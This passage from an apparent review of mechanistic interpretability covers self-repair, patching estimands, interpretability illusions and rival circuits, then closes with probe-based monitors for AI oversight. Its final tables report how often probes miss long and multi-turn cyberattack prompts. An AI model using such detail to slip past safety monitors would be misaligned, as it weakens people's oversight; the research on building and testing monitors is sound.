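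Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is much less regular for individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, self-repair partly offset the ablation of many later-layer heads on average, but the amount for a single head varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the result of ablation.

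Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the divisor falls from S to S′, which scales up everything left. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only indicative. Recomputing the normalisation is enough to account for this part of the repair.

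The rest is harder to predict. Some of it comes from MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's contribution and now cancel less. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so a fixed list of backups would not be enough to correct the estimates.

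### Erasure in ordinary runs

A component that erases another's contribution can make the other's total effect zero, just as a backup can. But an eraser is active in the original run, so it has its own direct effect and the gradient includes its response, whereas an inactive backup has no direct effect and may have no gradient.

Erasure seems to be common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

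This correlation could have had a common cause, so they multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the next layer's response. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing vector instead, especially early in the model.

They also calculated the next layer's Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input. In many of the directions the first layer wrote to most strongly, the next layer cancelled the change almost completely. In others, it increased the change by about half. This calculation uses only gradients, so researchers can detect this kind of erasure without intervening, at least for small changes.

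The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model used in many studies of direct attribution. It is present in models such as Llama 3 and Gemma, where direct effects may be a worse guide to what remains in the final stream.

### Production and dependence

If a component's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0, did it cause the output? The philosopher Ned Hall argued that we use the word "cause" for two relations, production and dependence. In production, one event brings about another through a connected process. In dependence, the second event would not have happened without the first.

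Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Direct attribution is closer to measuring production, while patching measures dependence. The name movers helped produce the answer by writing "Mary" into the final stream, but the answer barely depended on them. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that had the effect or with the layers that would have compensated. In Hall's terms, the layer that had the effect produced the answer, but the answer did not depend on it because the other layers would have compensated.

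An effect can also depend on something that does not produce it. If a friend holds back a bystander who is about to catch Suzy's rock, the shattering depends on the friend, even though the friend didn't throw the rock. The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" have a similar role, which is why direct attribution assigns them little of the effect.

Direct attribution is an imperfect measure of production. It covers only the last step, from a component to the output, and it counts a contribution in full even if another component later erases it. It may still be preferable to patching for explaining a particular answer, but anyone who plans to remove a component needs to know what depends on it.

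### Causes that one test at a time can miss

Dependence is difficult to establish even with unlimited patching of single components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes one reason, overdetermination, in which several causes are active and each is sufficient without the others. For example, if two edges carry the same information, the effect remains when either is removed alone, so removing them one at a time would miss both.

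Backup heads are different because the main cause normally keeps the backup out of use, which philosophers call preemption. Mueller suggests that preemption is easier to uncover, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and look for others whose effects grow. With overdetermination, they may have no known component to start from, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets to test.

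It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up to some extent, so removing one has a measurable effect.

The other problem is that dependence does not always carry over from one link of a chain to the next. In an example that Mueller credits to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. As a formula,

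survival = 1 − boulder + duck, where duck = boulder.

Survival is 1 whether the boulder is 1 or 0, because the boulder's two effects cancel. Similarly, the output may not depend on component A even if A strongly affects component B and B strongly affects the output. Mueller recommends reading each link in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins, unless the component between A and the output is a bottleneck that A can control. A layer's whole residual stream is such a bottleneck, but single heads and neurons rarely are.

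A search that keeps only the components that affect the output can miss parts of the mechanism. In Pythia-70M, researchers had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the output, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. These features help explain how the model recognises a list.

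### Noising and denoising

Patching can start from either of two prompts. Let a be a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a′ a corrupted one, on which it does not. Write Y(a, a′) for the output when the model runs on a but the component under test has its activation from a′. The two versions of patching are

noising = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)
denoising = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′).

Noising is the test for necessity described earlier, and denoising is the test for sufficiency.

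Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these are different estimands. In denoising, every route around the component keeps its corrupted value, so any change in the output must have passed through the component. They call this the pure indirect effect. Subtracting it from the noising result gives

interaction = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a) + Y(a′, a′).

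Noising therefore measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, which is how much the component's effect changes when everything that bypasses it switches from corrupted to clean. The paper calls this sum the natural indirect effect, but Pearl used that name for the denoising quantity.

Three tiny models show what its sign can mean. In each, components h and r are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and we patch h.

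| Output | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + r | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h × r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(h, r) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only noising detects h when the model needs both h and the other component, while only denoising detects it when either component is enough, as in overdetermination. Mueller therefore recommends using both tests, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

The "pure" effect that denoising measures is a component's effect when everything else is corrupted, so it still depends on context. If we swapped the labels of the two prompts, each test would become the other with its sign reversed, and the interaction would stay the same.

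### How much the two tests disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by noising and by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The names are swapped | 0.919 |
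| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

A claim that one head matters more than another can thus depend on which way the researcher copied the activations. The average effects on the logit difference for five heads in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, show how large the disagreement can be:

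| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| 8.6 | Steers the name movers | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 10.7 | Writes against the right name | −1.61 | −1.25 |

Head 9.9 ranks first in importance among all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 drops from second to 142nd, and corrupting it improves the answer. These name movers resemble h in the max(h, r) model because much of their effect disappears when the rest of the model has clean input.

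Heads 8.6 and 5.5 resemble h in the h × r model. Restoring either one in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads it works with are missing necessary information. Head 5.5, for example, helps detect repetition, but the corrupted prompt has three different names and so contains no repetition.

The sign of the interaction does not identify which components can replace each other, even though a negative interaction could suggest that one stands in for another. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions, but for three of them, the effect of noising barely changed when Vaidvanathan and colleagues first ablated the name movers. Another backup, head 10.2, had a small interaction, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

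This means that a head can be a backup by one measure and not by another. It does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose their backup heads by their direct effects after the ablation and replaced activations with averages instead of values from a matched prompt.

### Ablating groups of heads

Because components interact, we also can't find their joint effect by adding up their individual effects. In GPT-2's greater-than task, ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined (0.891), because each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated.

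For larger groups, the total effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so measuring each head separately does not determine the effect of removing the whole circuit.

When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. Ablating the circuit alone caused the larger drop on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

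The other 118 heads explain the difference. Their contribution to the task depends on whether the circuit is intact, so no single number can describe it. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, because they help the model, but raises it by 1.08 without the circuit, because they then push the model towards the wrong name.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output. If Ψ is smooth,

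|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ).

The norms ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ measure how far each part moves. The curvature is the size of Ψ's matrix of second derivatives, and the bound uses its largest value over the region between the four runs. The proof starts by expressing the interaction as a difference between two differences. Writing each one as an integral of a slope leaves an integral of second derivatives.

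In the h × r model, both components move by 1 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the interaction. If the corrupted prompt lowers each component only from 1 to 0.9, the interaction is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Noising then gives an effect of 0.10 and denoising gives 0.09, so the choice between them makes little difference.

The interaction is zero if Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) over this region and, more generally, whenever the effects of the component and its bypass add. Researchers test methods for finding circuits on transformers that the program Tracr builds from hand-written code, and the effects often add in these models. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the interactions in trained ones.

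The bound also helps to explain when gradient estimates are accurate, because curvature also makes them inaccurate. When the prompts differ little and the later layers are nearly affine between them, the gradient estimate, noising and denoising should therefore all give similar results. The direct effect can still be very different from all three, because even linear later layers can amplify or cancel what a component writes.

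In practice, a researcher can't confirm from one run's derivatives that these conditions hold, because a backup component that switches on abruptly may produce no curvature beforehand.

Choosing very similar prompts also limits what the comparison can reveal. A corrupted prompt that only swaps the names still contains a repeated name, so much of the machinery for detecting repetition behaves as before. Noising with this prompt would leave head 5.5 out of the top 26 heads, but the head ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. The prompts that give the most reliable estimates from methods that take little compute may therefore be the wrong ones for the question.

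### Unnatural activations

So far, patching has served as the standard for judging other methods, but an intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Even when a patched head has a value from a real prompt, its combination with the rest of the network may be new. Replacing activations with their average can be worse, because the average itself may never occur. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, while their average is at the centre.

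Patching a direction inside a component carries a further risk, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units and computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃.

The third unit alone produces the output. The first holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if something changed it.

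If we now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5, the activations move along this direction from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the first unit differs between the runs. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the network stores x along this direction, even though the network never uses it to compute its output.

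The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching that direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders removed 46.7% of the logit difference on average. Patching the whole MLP layer had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the right answer.

The weights helped expose the problem. This layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions in its hidden space have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the patched direction that lay in this disconnected space reduced the patch's effect to 13.5%. Matrix algebra identifies the disconnected part, and recorded activations can show whether the remainder is normally dormant, so evidence gathered without intervening can help check the result of an intervention.

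Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching along directions. They found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 where patching removed 140.7% of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. Patching without the direction's disconnected part still removed 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

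The objection has some force for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden space would make the "illusory" direction the one the network uses to compute its output, so the distinction depends on how we describe the network. The objection is less convincing for GPT-2. There, a comparable change of description would have to mix the MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and removing a part of the patch that cannot affect the output by itself eliminated most of its effect.

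The problem extends beyond directions in MLP layers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers any intervention that pushes activations away from their natural values. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists, among the assumptions behind activation patching, that the patch activates no new pathways. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them.

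A patched run correctly shows what would happen under a particular ablation, even if the patch puts the model in an unnatural state. But it can mislead about how the model normally works if the patch activates an otherwise dormant pathway. Direct attribution avoids this risk because it uses activations from an ordinary run.

Some self-repair may be an artefact of unnatural states. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate compensation, but then found that part of it came only from a change in the normalisation's divisor. They recommend either avoiding ablation with zeros, which can change the divisor the most, or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation. Holding it fixed leaves out a response that does occur when the head is missing, so it suits questions about the head's role better than questions about the effect of removing it.

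## Whether the explanation is unique

A researcher can measure a component's effect correctly without showing that their explanation of the model is unique. The claim "Head 9.9 affects the answer" is about what happens when we change head 9.9, while "This circuit is how the model does the task" also implies that no rival circuit explains the model equally well. Joshi and colleagues point out that this gap arises because the evidence does not rule out the rivals, and that it has nothing to do with the rungs of Pearl's ladder.

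### One circuit, two readings

A circuit can have more than one interpretation even when we know every weight. This network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 0.5), output = 3h₁ − 4h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this as logic, we must decide which values of each neuron count as "on". If h₁ is on at 1 or above and h₂ is on only at 1.5, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "h₁ and not h₂". If instead h₁ is on only at 2 and h₂ is on at 0.5 or above, then h₁ computes AND, h₂ computes OR, and the output is "h₂ and not h₁". Both descriptions fit every value in the table.

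In this network, one patch is enough to tell whether h₁ computes OR or AND. We can run the network on (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with 2, its value for (1, 1). If h₁ computes OR, it was already on, so the output should still count as 1. If h₁ computes AND, the patch turns it on and the output should fall to 0. The actual output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which fits OR. In slightly larger networks, many explanations pass this kind of test.

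### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and used them to test the two common interpretability strategies.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the validation data with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation passed if it assigned a logic gate to every neuron in the circuit and the gates fitted the neurons' activations.

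The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps. The algorithm is tested by patching activations between inputs, and it passes if it predicts the output correctly for every patch.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR, 85 circuits passed the tests. Each had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. For the other strategy, only two of the 56 XOR formulas that the search could produce were tried. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. The tests therefore failed to determine which circuit produces the network's output, what a given circuit computes, which algorithm the network follows, and where in the network that algorithm is.

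As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

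These numbers overstate the problem, because the same algorithm on different neurons counts as two rival explanations, and because XOR has only four possible inputs (plus some noise), which makes the test easy to pass. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks and more redundancy on simpler tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

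A harder task does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Trying to break the tie

A 2026 series of posts, "Which Circuit is it?", tried to choose between rival circuits in small XOR networks. It first tested observational faithfulness, meaning that a circuit gives the same output as the full network on every input in a chosen set. Several circuits passed this test on the four basic inputs. Adding noise or using unusual inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not separate the two best circuits, labeled 34 and 44.

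These tests did distinguish between circuits in a network trained without noise, but they ranked them inconsistently. Circuit 44 performed better than circuit 47 under noise but worse on unusual inputs. Some circuits gave the right answer more often than the full network. The network had been trained only on the four basic inputs, so there was little reason to expect it, or any part of it, to follow XOR on other inputs.

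The next post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, tested the circuits with interventions. When the researchers changed neurons that the circuit and the full network share, circuit 34 matched the full network's response slightly better than circuit 44 did. Extreme changes did not help distinguish the circuits, probably because the neurons' activation function flattens out at large values. Changing neurons outside the circuit made little difference within their normal range, but larger changes broke the match for every circuit, so the assumption that these neurons don't matter held only under normal conditions.

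*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then patched whole circuits at once. Several circuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Circuit 34 stood out because the rest of the network was less able to restore the right answer without it and less able to disrupt the answer when changed. But circuit 34 is defined only as a set of neurons, and versions that kept different connections between those neurons all scored the same, so the interventions narrowed the choice but did not identify a unique explanation.

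### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits that perform the indirect object task in GPT-2. They trained a mask to keep as few of the model's roughly 32,500 edges as possible while the model still got the right answer with the other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

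The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name the higher score on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups of the kind Wang and colleagues found, because they are already active when the model runs normally. This doesn't show that GPT-2 has two independent mechanisms, because the second circuit works in isolation but doesn't keep the full model working once the first is removed. Removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second one's edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance. The search deliberately favoured circuits whose removal had this effect.

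A search that rewards accuracy can also assemble a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the full model does not. The smallest circuit in the study, which has three edges and is right on 86.7% of sentences, may be an example. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

In the full model, head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds its queries or keys, so the words in the sentence can't affect where it attends. It probably attends evenly and suppresses each occurrence of a name. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" is suppressed more and "Mary" scores higher. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, without the heads that detect the repetition and steer the name movers.

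Chen and colleagues also tested whether these three edges are necessary. Cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain, and cutting one edge should break it.

In a separate test, the search could not use any of the three edges, and it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when the sentences were split by the order of the names, it found small, accurate circuits for each order. Whether the three edges are necessary therefore depends on what counts as one task.

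How much rival circuits overlap also depends on the standard they have to meet. Using another pruning method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to score the right name above the wrong one with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their edges under the looser standard and 34% under the stricter one.

Some non-uniqueness is probably unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that very different circuits can produce almost the same output if the edges' contributions are roughly additive. There are so many possible subsets of edges that some with little in common must have nearly equal total contributions.

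### Different edges, similar behaviour

Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task where a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four word-frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and used a patching-based search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

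In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by an average of 36.6%, while circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped by only 38.5%. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the extraction process, so it is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Makou and colleagues also found that edges identified for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

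The tests could have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

But their edges connect whole components, so the tests can't detect when a head uses different signals for different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found head 9.9 does.

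### How much depends on the researcher's choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for circuits, including the type of ablation, the measure of success and the cutoff for keeping edges. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was again indirect object identification. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

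Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that early layers play the main role (41% of circuits), followed by the statement that late layers do (28%).

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, statements only about layers differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches find something real about the model, but a researcher's choices can still change the conclusion.

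Mahale also reports that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The apparent conflict with Makou and colleagues may come from how the circuits were chosen. Circuits that all do a task well may be interchangeable even if circuits chosen by different standards are not. In all but the smallest model, every circuit in the copying study recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. About half of Mahale's circuits passed a test of how much damage their removal does, which a circuit can pass without being able to perform the task alone.

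Some of the instability is ordinary sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) finds that a component's exact effect varies widely from one input to another. Gradient approximations add more error, and small changes in the data or settings can then produce very different circuits. The paper recommends repeating each analysis on resampled data and reporting how stable the result is. In the copying study, keeping only the edges found in most repeated runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

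### How unique an explanation needs to be

A network's weights determine the result of every intervention on it. The explanation is still ambiguous because a circuit leaves out most of the network, and many rival circuits that leave out different parts of the same network can pass the usual tests.

One reply is that researchers only need to identify an equivalence class, which is a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues propose that the purpose of an explanation determines how narrow this class must be. They give three examples for the features in a model's activations:

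| Purpose | What researchers need to identify | What can stay undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | The features up to a reversible linear mixture and a shift | Which direction belongs to which feature |
| Steering a concept | The subspace that holds the concept | The directions within that subspace |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Each individual feature | Order and scale |

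A linear classifier can adjust its weights to undo any reversible mixing of the features, so it works even when the individual features haven't been identified. Editing one fact without disturbing others requires identifying them. Joshi and colleagues present these claims as starting points for research, and still ask how weak a class would be enough for reliable steering or editing.

The same reasoning applies to circuits. A researcher who wants a compact stand-in for a model on familiar prompts can use any circuit that matches the model's outputs on those prompts, but someone trying to remove a behaviour needs to know about every pathway that could still produce it.

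Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic reply, that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the behaviour. They compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison doesn't fit every case, because no experiment can distinguish the two versions of mechanics, but intervening on the network did distinguish circuit 34 from circuit 44.

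Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. This seems right for anyone who plans to use an explanation in new situations. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

Another option is to test whether two models use the same algorithm, without choosing a single explanation for either. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. If two models share an algorithm, each model's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

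On the indirect object task, this method gave average scores of 0.73 for pairs of GPT-2 models, 0.92 for pairs of Pythia models, and 0.13 for pairs from different families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve the task differently. But the method relies on a known circuit to decide which components are safe to alter, so it still depends on interventions and is still subject to the uncertainty about circuits.

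### Two audits of published claims

Researchers can also limit what they claim. In Joshi and colleagues' audit of 186 claims, 41% were worded one rung above the method and 12% were worded two rungs above it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average mismatch rate, 64%.

The papers were not a random sample, and seven language models that repeated the classifications agreed only moderately. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction.

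The coding rules also inflate the mismatch, because they count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" and treat "may encode" like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures how readers might take the wording and is not evidence against the findings.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a result would support a causal claim. They then had two people code a set of 30 papers, and again found no such section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. Only the audit of ten papers covered the main text, and it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

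The larger audit is more informative about abstracts. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. These counts are rough because the coders often disagreed about what qualifies as disclosing an assumption (kappa 0.26).

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm modelled on economics, where authors routinely state what their causal claims depend on. A paper should

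1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association,
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim,
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each,
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it, and
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

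Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The rival circuits that Chen and colleagues found cast doubt on the first assumption, which would be unnecessary if the claim were only to have found "a circuit".

To keep authors from filling the new section with boilerplate, Lin and Liu say reviewers should look for assumptions that some result could contradict. One way to test a claim about "the" circuit would be to repeat the search with a penalty for reusing edges and report how different the next circuit is.

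## When cheap attribution is reliable enough for oversight

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how it will be used. People who oversee an AI system may want to decide which conversations to review, find out why the model gave a particular answer, judge how it will behave in new conditions, or remove a behaviour. *What's your Use Case?* (2023) similarly proposes splitting the broad goal of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims that each need their own kind of test.

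### What overseers ask for

| Request | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | Flag conversations in which a user may be planning a cyberattack | A correlation that holds on the conversations the monitor will see |
| An explanation of one output | Find out why the model approved this payment | Direct attributions for what wrote the answer, and patching on that prompt for what the answer depended on |
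| A prediction under new conditions | Judge whether the model will still refuse in an untested language | Tests in similar conditions, or a proof that covers them |
| A repair | Remove a component so that the model stops giving dangerous advice | The measured effect of the removal on that behaviour and on others |

A warning needs the least evidence because it doesn't have to identify a cause. The accent neuron in the earlier example has no effect on the language of the reply, but it would be a good warning that the model is about to reply in French, catching 90% of cases with no false alarms. If French users switched to keyboards without accents, the warning would fail completely, even though the model had not changed.

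Explaining one output requires causal evidence, but only for one prompt. If direct attributions and gradient scores produce a shortlist of 20 components, checking them by patching takes 20 runs. Skipping the check is risky because the layers with the largest attributions in Nadaf's reward models were often not those with the largest patching effects.

### Probes as monitors

A probe adds almost no computation to running a model, because it reads activations the model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools.

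With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model monitor caught 55%, but the probes used about a millionth of the computation. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed every language model McKenzie and colleagues prompted to do the same job.

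A false alarm rate of 1% can still be too high. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then out of 100,000 the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe could choose which conversations a more compute-intensive monitor should read, but could not decide by itself whom to block. Real traffic may also be harder to classify than their test data, because they used GPT-4o to label the data and discarded the cases it labeled ambiguous.

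In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes under several changes in the input. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares some of them with a version of the same model prompted to act as a monitor. All the probes except one were trained only on short prompts and conversations.

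| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
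| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

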